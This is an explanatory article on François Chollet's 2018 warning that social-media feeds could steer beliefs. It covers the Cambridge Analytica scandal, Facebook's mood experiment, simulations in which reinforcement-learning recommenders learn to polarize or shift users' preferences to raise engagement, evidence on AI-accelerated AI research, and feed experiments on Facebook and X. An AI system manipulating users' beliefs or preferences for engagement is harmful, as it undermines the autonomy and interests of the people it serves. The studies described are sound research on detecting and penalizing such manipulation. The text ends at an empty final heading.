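# François Chollet's 2018 essay "What worries me about AI"

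## Chollet and Facebook in March 2018

"What worries me about AI" is a 2018 essay by François Chollet, a French software engineer who was then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet argued that whoever runs the software that decides what people see on social media could use it to steer the beliefs and behaviour of whole populations, and that users should therefore set its goals. He made much of the same argument in a Twitter thread on 21 March 2018, while Facebook was facing scrutiny over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained personal data.

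Chollet was known in the field for Keras, a free library for building neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI. Keras gave programmers a simple way to use more complicated libraries, above all Google's TensorFlow. He released it in March 2015, and two years later the Keras project (2017) counted 100,000 users. He joined Google in August 2015, according to VentureBeat, which took the date from his LinkedIn profile. Keras ended up in the kind of product he warned about, recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees. When he left Google in 2024, *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!* (Jia and Amatriain, 2024) listed YouTube, Netflix and Spotify recommendations among the things Keras powers.

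In late 2017, a few months before the thread, Chollet argued in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that people were wrong to worry about self-improving AI rapidly becoming superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that humans keep most of their problem-solving ability in shared tools and knowledge, so a better brain alone would gain little. He added that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks elsewhere and tend to progress at a roughly linear pace, as he thought science had.

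The replies were quick and mostly unfavourable. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, responded almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asked why the same reasoning would not prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, who also depend on their environment. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had worked out. He thought world economic output plainly refuted the claim that self-reinforcing growth cannot be exponential, though he broadly accepted that recent science had progressed linearly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility. Boaz Barak, another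 computer scientist, had expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it, though not with the title, and he thought scientific progress was speeding up.

These objections seriously weaken the claim of "impossibility", because the existence of bottlenecks does not establish how far self-improvement can go before it reaches them. But Chollet's warning about social media does not depend on that dispute. It requires only software that is good at choosing posts, and he wrote in the thread that the threat needed no superintelligence.

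### How a feed ranks posts

People's friends post more than anyone has time to read, so a social network has to put the posts in some order. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, a recommender system selects and orders the posts. Facebook's News Feed was algorithmic. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) explained in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that Facebook kept developing and testing its ranking algorithm to show people what they would find "most relevant and engaging".

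Engagement here means measured activity (clicks, likes, comments and time spent). In outline, ranking by predicted engagement starts when a user opens the app and the system gathers the posts it could show. It uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to click on, like or comment on each post. It combines these estimates into a single score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then records what the user does and uses that record to improve later estimates.

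A made-up example shows how much the ranking depends on how the system combines these predictions. Suppose a cousin's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting a comment, while an angry political post has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If the company counts a comment as five likes, the photo scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and the political post scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.29, so the political post ranks first. If the company counts likes and comments equally, the photo ranks first, by 0.11 to 0.09. In either case, someone at the company has chosen the objective function (the quantity that engineers build an algorithm to maximize or minimize) without choosing either post.

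Other people's behaviour also affects the score, Fil Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, told Brian Gallagher for Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018). Ranking formulas factor in popularity, so the more a user's circle interacts with a piece of fake news, the more likely the user is to see it. People in the same circle tend to share opinions, so they tend to fall for the same stories. Menczer extended the criticism to search engines, which also try to predict what will engage people.

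The ranker in the example accounts only for the user's reaction to the next post. In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. A feed trained this way could in principle favour a post that brings little reward today because it makes the user more active next month. One way to increase later activity would be a preference shift, a recommender-caused change in what a user wants or believes.

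### Cambridge Analytica and the thread

Facebook was in the news that March for a different reason. On 16 March it suspended Cambridge Analytica, a data firm linked to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, along with the firm's parent company. Grewal (2018), Facebook's deputy general counsel, gave the company's account in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*. In this account, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology professor at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality-quiz app that about 270,000 people downloaded. They gave Kogan access to information such as their home city and the content they had liked. The app also collected more limited information about friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Kogan then broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica.

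The scandal was so large because the app also collected data about the friends of people who installed it. Press reports that week gave a figure of more than 50 million profiles, as Morris (2018) noted in *Fortune*, or about 185 for every person who installed the app. Facebook later raised its estimate to as many as 87 million. Grewal rejected the term "data breach" because, he said, everyone involved had consented and nobody had hacked anything. His claim about consent is fair for the people who took the quiz, but not for their friends, whose only "consent" was a privacy setting.

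Facebook had known since 2015. It had removed the app and obtained written assurances that Kogan and the others had destroyed the data, but, as Quartz (2018) pointed out, it had not told the public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged that for more than two years Facebook had presented misuse of user data to investors as a hypothetical risk when it knew that misuse had occurred (SEC, *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors*, 2019).

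Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said nothing in public for five days. On 21 March he conceded in a Facebook post that "we also made mistakes" (Kopytoff, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg Finally Speaks Out About Cambridge Analytica Crisis*). The same day he apologized on CNN, and Facebook promised to audit apps that had had access to large amounts of data. In full-page newspaper advertisements on 25 March, he said he was sorry the company had not done more at the time, according to Morris (2018, *Mark Zuckerberg Asks For Forgiveness With A Full-Page Newspaper Ad*).

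Chollet posted his thread on 21 March, the day Zuckerberg broke his silence, if Gallagher's dating is right. Writing in Nautilus on 22 March, Gallagher quoted from it as a tweet of "yesterday". VentureBeat and the Indian newspaper National Herald, in *Google staffer's Twitter appeal to not help Facebook's scary AI research*, both gave 22 March. Time zones may account for some of the difference, and the exact date does not affect the argument.

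Chollet wrote in response to the scandal, but he said he was more worried about Facebook's "use of digital information consumption as a psychological control vector" than about leaked data. He feared that Facebook could run an optimization loop, his term for repeatedly observing users and adjusting what they see until they think or act as wanted. Cambridge Analytica was an outside firm that got hold of data it should not have had, whereas Facebook already held the data and could reorder its own feed without anyone's permission. Chollet's worry would therefore have been the same if Kogan had never written his app, and auditing other people's apps does nothing to address it.

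The date of the essay is less certain. It was published by 10 May 2018, when the blog post *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* summarized it, but whether it came before or after the thread is unconfirmed. The two texts overlap. Shivar, in *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted a sentence from the essay about the human mind being vulnerable to "simple patterns of social manipulation", and the thread contains the same words. Chollet also mentioned in the thread that he had compiled a short list of psychological attack patterns, and the essay includes such a list. The overlap is consistent with the essay having grown out of the thread or the thread having been cut down from a draft of the essay.

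### The mood experiment

Chollet offered Facebook's own research as evidence that feeds can control people. In the thread, which Morlock Elloi copied to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience* (2018), Chollet wrote that Facebook had run experiments in which it was "able to successfully control the moods and decisions of unwitting users". He did not name the experiments. The best-known one that fits his claim about moods is Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's, published in 2014.

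The experiment ran for one week in January 2012 on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software labelled a friend's post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. The News Feed left out some positive posts for one group of users and some negative posts for another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user, but stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

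| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

All four changes went in the direction that emotional contagion would predict, and all four were statistically significant but tiny. The *d* in the table is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, and the largest effects here were 0.02. If word use followed a bell curve, a *d* of that size would mean that a random person from the higher group scores higher than a random person from the lower group 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The roughly 620,000 participants who posted during the week wrote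 about 122 million words, a little under 200 each, so a drop of one positive word per thousand comes to about a fifth of a word per person.

The change in how much people wrote was easier to see. Users who were shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, compared with 0.3% fewer for users who were shown fewer negative posts. A company that ranks posts by engagement would have reason to care about how much its users write.

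Kramer and his co-authors acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that they were important, because the intervention was slight and many other things in a person's day affect mood. At Facebook's scale, even a *d* of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A critic at The Society Pages, a sociology site, replied that a sample this large makes statistically significant results likely even when the effect is tiny. Both points are correct. Random assignment and a huge sample give good grounds for believing that the effect was real, but they are not evidence that it was large. Posts are also an imperfect measure of mood, because someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may write less cheerfully just to match the tone, without feeling any worse.

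The word "unwitting", at least, was fair. Facebook treated users' agreement to its general data policy, which everyone accepts on joining, as consent to the research. After the paper appeared, the journal's editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out, although Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research.

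"Successfully control" was not a fair description of the result. Facebook changed the average wording of status updates by an amount too small for any individual to notice, and the experiment did not measure decisions such as votes or purchases. But the result does not set an upper limit on what a feed can do. The experiment lasted one week and used a word-counting filter that dropped posts without regard to who was reading and never adjusted to how they responded. Chollet was worried about software that would tailor posts to each reader and adjust to their responses for years.

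## The argument that feeds can steer beliefs

This account of the essay's argument is based on Morlock Elloi's March 2018 copy of Chollet's Twitter thread, the summary of the essay in *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, and *François Chollet*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

In the thread, Chollet started from two trends: people were living more of their lives online, and AI was getting better. The trends met in the software that decides which articles people read, whose opinions they see and who sees theirs. His argument then went roughly as follows:

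1. Platforms observe what users read, write and like, and build psychological profiles from it.
2. The same platforms choose what those users see.
3. Anyone who can both observe people and act on them can run an optimization loop.
4. Human minds have fixed weaknesses, such as sensitivity to approval and disapproval, which the loop can exploit.
5. Better AI makes the loop more effective.

He concluded that a company choosing someone's news for many years would in effect control that person's political beliefs.

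Facebook could certainly have run such an optimization loop. But even a well-designed loop is limited by how far posts can move beliefs, and Facebook's mood experiment had found only tiny effects on what people wrote.

Platforms also observe less than Chollet suggested. He wrote that Facebook could "measure everything about us", but it records only behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for both, yet an article about federal politics would probably interest only Alice.

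Chollet called the mind a "static, vulnerable system" and compared its weaknesses to security flaws that nobody can patch, because they are part of human psychology. Even if the weaknesses are permanent, people can change how they respond to a feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) mathematically models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Under some conditions, recommendations stop directly affecting these users' opinions in the long run, but the users consume less content. People have to suspect that a feed is influencing them before they can resist it, though, and in 2019 Chollet thought very few did.

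In the thread, Chollet also addressed why nobody had seen mass control if it was already possible in theory: "We're really bad at AI". Until 2015, he said, the whole industry targeted advertisements with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, which was why so many ads seemed irrelevant. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, had started to reach feeds and ad networks only around 2016. He may be right, but political beliefs may also just be hard to change. If weak AI was the obstacle, feeds should have become noticeably better at changing minds as their software improved after 2018, whereas stubborn beliefs would have made the improvement much smaller.

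### Political control and engagement

Chollet described the tactics in more detail in 2019, when he told the interviewer Lex Fridman what he could do if he controlled someone's feed. He thought a controller could use the close tie between people's political beliefs and their identity. The controller could show only news that makes the world look a certain way. It could also encourage the user to post about politics and then choose who saw the posts. To strengthen a belief the user had posted, it would show the post to people who agreed, and their likes would reinforce the belief. To get the user to drop the belief, it would show the post to opponents, whose attacks would at least make the user think twice before posting it again and might make the user stop believing it.

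Choosing who sees a user's posts is the most distinctive of these tactics. A newspaper owner can select news but cannot decide which of a reader's acquaintances will hear the reader's opinions. This tactic is also hard to detect, because the likes and attacks come from real people who mean them.

This argument assumes that whoever controls the feed wants people to hold particular opinions. In the same interview, Chollet conceded that feed algorithms did not then have "any explicit political goal", though he thought that could change if a totalitarian government took over a platform. But he was already worried about feeds optimized for engagement. He argued that fake news gets more clicks than real news because its writers can make it as surprising or outrageous as they like.

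The concession narrows the warning considerably. A feed that maximizes engagement could make people angrier or worse informed without moving them towards any party or policy its owner favours. This harm can be serious and can happen without bad intentions, but it isn't political control. Evidence that engagement ranking spreads outrage would support Chollet's complaint about side effects, but it wouldn't show that anyone can choose what a population believes.

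### Why looking ahead matters

Reinforcement learning gives both dangers the same mathematical form. At step *t*, a user is in some state *s*<sub>t</sub>, which includes the user's interests and beliefs. The system shows a post *a*<sub>t</sub> and receives a reward *r*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It looks for the way of choosing posts that maximizes the expected value of

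*r*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + γ*r*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + γ²*r*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the reward from the next post counts. The user's next state depends on the current state and the post shown, so changing the user now can increase later rewards. If the feed were used for deliberate political control, the reward would measure whether the user expresses the desired belief. An ordinary commercial feed uses engagement as the reward, and any change in belief is only a means of increasing engagement.

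In an invented example of this effect, a feed shows a user 20 posts, each either calm or outraged, and all clicks count equally (γ = 1). The chance that the user clicks on a calm post stays at 40%. The chance for an outraged post starts at 30% and rises by 2 percentage points with each one shown, up to a maximum of 60%. Twenty calm posts bring an expected 20 × 0.40 = 8.0 clicks. Twenty outraged posts bring an expected 9.6 clicks, from 0.30 + 0.32 + … + 0.60 for the first 16 and 0.60 for each of the last four.

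A system that looks one post ahead compares 40% with 30% and picks calm every time, so the user never changes. A system that looks 20 posts ahead picks outrage, even though nobody has told it to make the user angry. It gets fewer clicks at first, but the user ends up clicking on outraged posts twice as often as at the start. The two strategies tie in total clicks after exactly 11 posts, so a system that looks only ten ahead would still choose calm. With discounting, outrage still wins over 20 posts at γ = 0.9, but calm wins at γ = 0.8.

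### Experiments on simulated users

The example assumes the system can predict how the user will change. Two studies, first released in 2021 and 2022, tested whether a system could learn something like this on its own.

Kasirzadeh and Evans called this behaviour "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations did not affect users' preferences. The planner in the invented example fits this definition because it would choose calm posts if outraged posts stayed at 30%.

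Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user, including a "strong left" user who began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also built in a polarization effect, based on studies of real social media users, in which seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

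With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the time, it showed centrist and left-wing posts to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not try to shift centrists because it could not polarize them. The strategy also worked on types of user that were not in the training data.

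In this simulation, showing people opposing views strengthened their own, whereas Chollet expected attacks from opponents to weaken a belief. Both may be true, since reading an opponent's post is different from being attacked by an opponent. A learning system can learn by trial and error how people react, so its designers don't need to settle the question in advance.

Tampering earned surprisingly little extra reward, though. The researchers compared it with a crude recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. This recommender earned a similar total reward, though it was not designed to polarize anyone. Yet retraining with Q-learning kept producing the tampering strategy. So a company could end up with manipulation simply because the algorithm found that strategy first, even in cases where giving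 it up would sacrifice almost no reward.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that looked ahead with a "myopic" one that considered only the next choice. Their simulated users gradually moved towards preferences that the available content satisfied more easily. Some preferences were also easier to serve because they made users' choices more predictable. The researchers scored each user's chosen items against three sets of preferences: those the user held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

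| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked ahead got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users would have found the items worthless by their original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less, so a system that looks just one step ahead can still change people. The penalty largely prevented the most extreme shifts, but it reduced engagement by about 30% compared with unpenalized reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues described this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would hardly agree.

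In both studies the researchers wrote the rules for how users changed, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results are therefore weak evidence of how easily real people change. They do fill a gap in Chollet's argument by showing that a system can learn to manipulate users when its only goal is engagement. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, studied deliberate control instead, rewarding recommenders for polarizing or depolarizing simulated users. He stressed that he was not trying to prove that anyone was doing this, or even that the methods of the time made it possible.

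Some newer simulations use language models to play the users. In one test in *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 such users only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and generally gave lower ratings to very different genres. No researcher had to write an equation for how tastes change, but language models learn from human writing, which often describes people growing to like what is familiar, so the models may simply be reproducing that idea. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out more generally that simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold outside them, while studies of real users tend to be short and subject to the platforms' rules.

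### How far real feeds plan ahead

A feed that only predicts the next click cannot use the planning strategies in these simulations. Commercial feeds have been moving beyond that kind of prediction. By 2022, according to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube, Meta (Facebook's parent company) and others had published notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, with significant gains in real use. But the change has been slow. *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving an existing industrial system to reinforcement learning as costly and risky, and its method mainly improves results within a single continuous session of use.

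A more recent case is Pinterest, a platform for sharing and saving images. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has added rewards for later behaviour to several parts of its service. These cover deeper engagement later in a session, signs of negative engagement, and whether people take up uses beyond their established interests. In randomized tests on live users, the rewards improved measures of engagement and retention. The system balances these predicted later benefits against immediate engagement, which is less ambitious than planning a long sequence of posts.

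The reward for new uses comes close to rewarding a preference shift, although someone who starts saving recipes may always have liked cooking. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a feed can miss an existing interest and discover it later. A recommender that rarely shows a user some kind of content gets little chance to learn whether the user likes it. If the platform temporarily shows more of it, the system learns from the response, and the feed can stay different after the intervention ends. When clicks on a topic increase, it is therefore impossible to tell from click records alone whether the feed has discovered an interest, created one, or done some of both.

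At least some platforms thus optimize their feeds for results beyond the next click. But none of these papers describes a feed that plans over the "many years" of Chollet's thread or chooses posts to produce a political opinion.

### The comparison with superintelligence

Chollet thought feeds could already manipulate people without superintelligence. A feed doesn't need to understand politics or have aims of its own, and it can influence billions of people at once. The simulations support him here, since the recommender that tampered with users used plain Q-learning, which is simpler than the deep learning that large platforms would need.

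He was less consistent about how good the AI would have to be. In the essay, as summarized in *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, he wrote of a "sufficiently advanced" algorithm. In the thread, he said the weakness of AI was holding manipulation back. By 2019 he was saying that AI "even in its current state" might be enough when combined with the internet. He seems to have expected the threshold to be near the technology of the time and far below superintelligence.

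Even if feeds can steer beliefs, people should worry about manipulation instead of superintelligence only if superintelligence is also remote or unlikely. For that claim, Chollet relied on the view he had set out in his 2017 essay, which he restated more carefully in 2019. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to make better versions of itself, was "absolutely a real thing", but that he still expected bottlenecks to keep progress roughly linear, as in science, even with exponentially growing resources. He called this an intuition, not a proof, and declined to predict what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years.

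By late 2026 there was direct evidence on AI that helps to build AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

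*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports two METR findings that bear directly on Chollet's argument. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. But the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models, and tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

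In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if AI now does much of the work that keeps progress at its usual pace, which would fit Chollet's view of science rather well.

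Anthropic's record is a poor match for Chollet's expectation of roughly linear progress. It shows an acceleration that extra computing power does not explain, with no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Doubling the pace of progress is not an intelligence explosion, and Chollet never denied that AI could speed up research, but the acceleration is a good reason not to treat superintelligence as a distant concern. It is also a reason to worry about feeds. Chollet thought mass manipulation had not worked because AI was too weak, so if he was right, faster progress in AI brings that danger closer too.

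## Objections in 2018 and the experiments since

Journalists who responded to Chollet in March 2018 mostly addressed his Twitter thread rather than his essay. VentureBeat, National Herald and Nautilus all based their coverage on the thread. One exception was *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, which discussed the essay in May and sympathetically described Chollet as having "an Oppenheimer moment". The thread omits his proposal to let users set their feeds' goals, so the press debated the danger and largely ignored this remedy.

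The most detailed criticism was The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind*, which argued that Chollet underestimated how hard it is to change people's minds. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the site that, by one estimate, seeing one more ad shifts the votes of about two people in 10,000. He thought that, with some exceptions, it is hard to change many people's minds about prominent candidates and issues. The Verge added that politics is part of people's identity, so an algorithm can reinforce a conservative's beliefs much more easily than turn that person into a liberal.

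Nyhan's figure is for a single ad, whereas Chollet was worried about years of posts. If the effects simply added up, one ad a day for a year would shift 730 votes in 10,000. The effects probably don't add up like that, since the most persuadable people would presumably switch first. But campaign ads normally compete with the other side's ads, which a platform that wanted to persuade people could hide. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that mass persuasion can happen quickly, but it is a poor guide to the effect of years of one-sided posts.

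The Verge also argued that Chollet's scenario would be truly frightening only if Facebook were people's sole source of news, and surveys by the Pew Research Center showed that it wasn't. That condition is too strict, because a feed that moved 2% of voters could decide a close election even if those voters also watched television. But Chollet had claimed that Facebook in effect controlled people's whole worldview, and other sources of news make that much less plausible. The Verge also cited economists who found that polarization had grown fastest among elderly Americans, who use the internet least, so feeds were probably not its main cause.

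### Why Chollet singled out Facebook

Glenn Greenwald, a journalist at The Intercept, praised the thread but pointed out that Google was also "a major exploiter of artificial intelligence" with little public oversight. Chollet called this "the laziest kind of thinking". As Nautilus reported, he argued that only Facebook combined four things: an opaque algorithmic feed as its product, large experiments in manipulating moods and opinions, a central place in an election scandal, and "morally bankrupt leadership". Facebook's heavy investment in AI seems to have been the deciding factor for him, because he could see only worrying uses for AI at a company whose product was a feed. He thought the threat could apply to Twitter in principle, but that in practice it "almost entirely" didn't, and that essentially none of it applied to Google, Amazon or Apple. He called Google products such as Gmail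 and Android "anti-Facebook" because he thought they empowered people instead of wasting their time.

Chollet's defence of Google is unconvincing. Google's YouTube tracks what people watch and chooses what to suggest next, so it meets both of his conditions for an optimization loop. The Verge pointed out that YouTube's recommendations routinely led people to extremist content without anyone intending it. Facebook's scandal and leadership are facts about how that company had behaved, and The Verge replied that Google and Amazon were each "only one bad leader away" from becoming menaces. Chollet's near-exemption of Twitter is also harder to defend now, because some of the best evidence that a feed can change political opinions comes from Twitter, since renamed X.

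VentureBeat advised its readers to "consider the source". Google and Facebook both used AI to choose what people saw and competed for the same AI researchers, so Google stood to gain when Chollet urged researchers not to help Facebook. Chollet told his followers that working at Google was "a deliberate choice", that he would leave if he became uncomfortable, and that he would have left Facebook in 2017. His employer's interests are a reason to be sceptical of the part of his argument that excuses Google, though they don't make the argument wrong.

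Two academics made comments to Nautilus that support Chollet's complaint about feeds designed to maximise engagement, though neither said that Facebook controlled anyone's politics. Fil Menczer said that ranking algorithms exploit and feed confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. He thought people were more vulnerable now that they shaped their own sources of information than when they watched the evening news or read a local paper. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University said that Facebook was designed to make money, not to improve its users morally or intellectually.

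Olia Lialina made a different complaint when she replied on the mailing list to which Morlock Elloi had copied the thread. She found the use of the term "AI" arbitrary and inconsistent. She had a point, because Chollet warned that "AI algorithms" already ruled people's digital lives but explained the lack of mass control by saying that the industry had barely begun to use good AI.

### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

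In 2018 neither side had a direct test of what feed algorithms do to political attitudes. Nyhan later helped run one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed.

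Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

Other experiments in the same project had similar results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Another removed reshared posts and did not significantly change polarization.

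These results are evidence against the idea that Facebook's ordinary feed was maintaining people's beliefs from week to week. They are weaker evidence about how people came to hold those beliefs. The participants were already Facebook or Instagram users, so three months without the algorithm might not undo the effects of years with it. Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short. They also noted that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence what the friends posted and shared.

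Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta also changed the feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. It estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

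This criticism mainly weakens the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would. Its implications for the political results are less clear. At worst, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, and the normal version might have had a larger effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on

On X, researchers could test the effects of switching a feed algorithm on as well as off, because users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X played no part in the study. The 4,965 people who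 completed it included some who switched the algorithm on, some who switched it off, and some who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points |
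| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 points |

Each figure compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were.

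The switch-on results come from the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, and the figure for followed accounts comes from only 556 of them. These small numbers make the intervals wide, and the true effect on policy priorities could be less than one point or nearly nine. But the result doesn't depend on a few favourable questions. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That effect is small, but six times the largest effect in Facebook's mood experiment. At that size, a random person from the switched-on group would score as more conservative than a random person from the comparison group about 53% of the time.

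The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The Verge made roughly the same argument in 2018. The people whose views shifted were mainly Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The feed seems to have pushed people further in a direction they were already open to.

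Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists, whose posts they will still see if they return to a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had not switched the algorithm on.

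If this explanation is right, it may also account for the lack of political effects at Facebook, where the experiment only switched the algorithm off. It also fits Chollet's remark that algorithms influence "who we keep in touch with". But the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out the influence of unmeasured ones, such as personality.

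The experiment shows that an ordinary commercial feed can move opinions in one political direction, but not that anyone at X chose the direction. Elon Musk had bought the company by then but did not publicly endorse Trump until a year later, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts when it was introduced in 2016. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the political tilt could be a by-product of ranking by engagement.

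### Re-ranking feeds for a political effect

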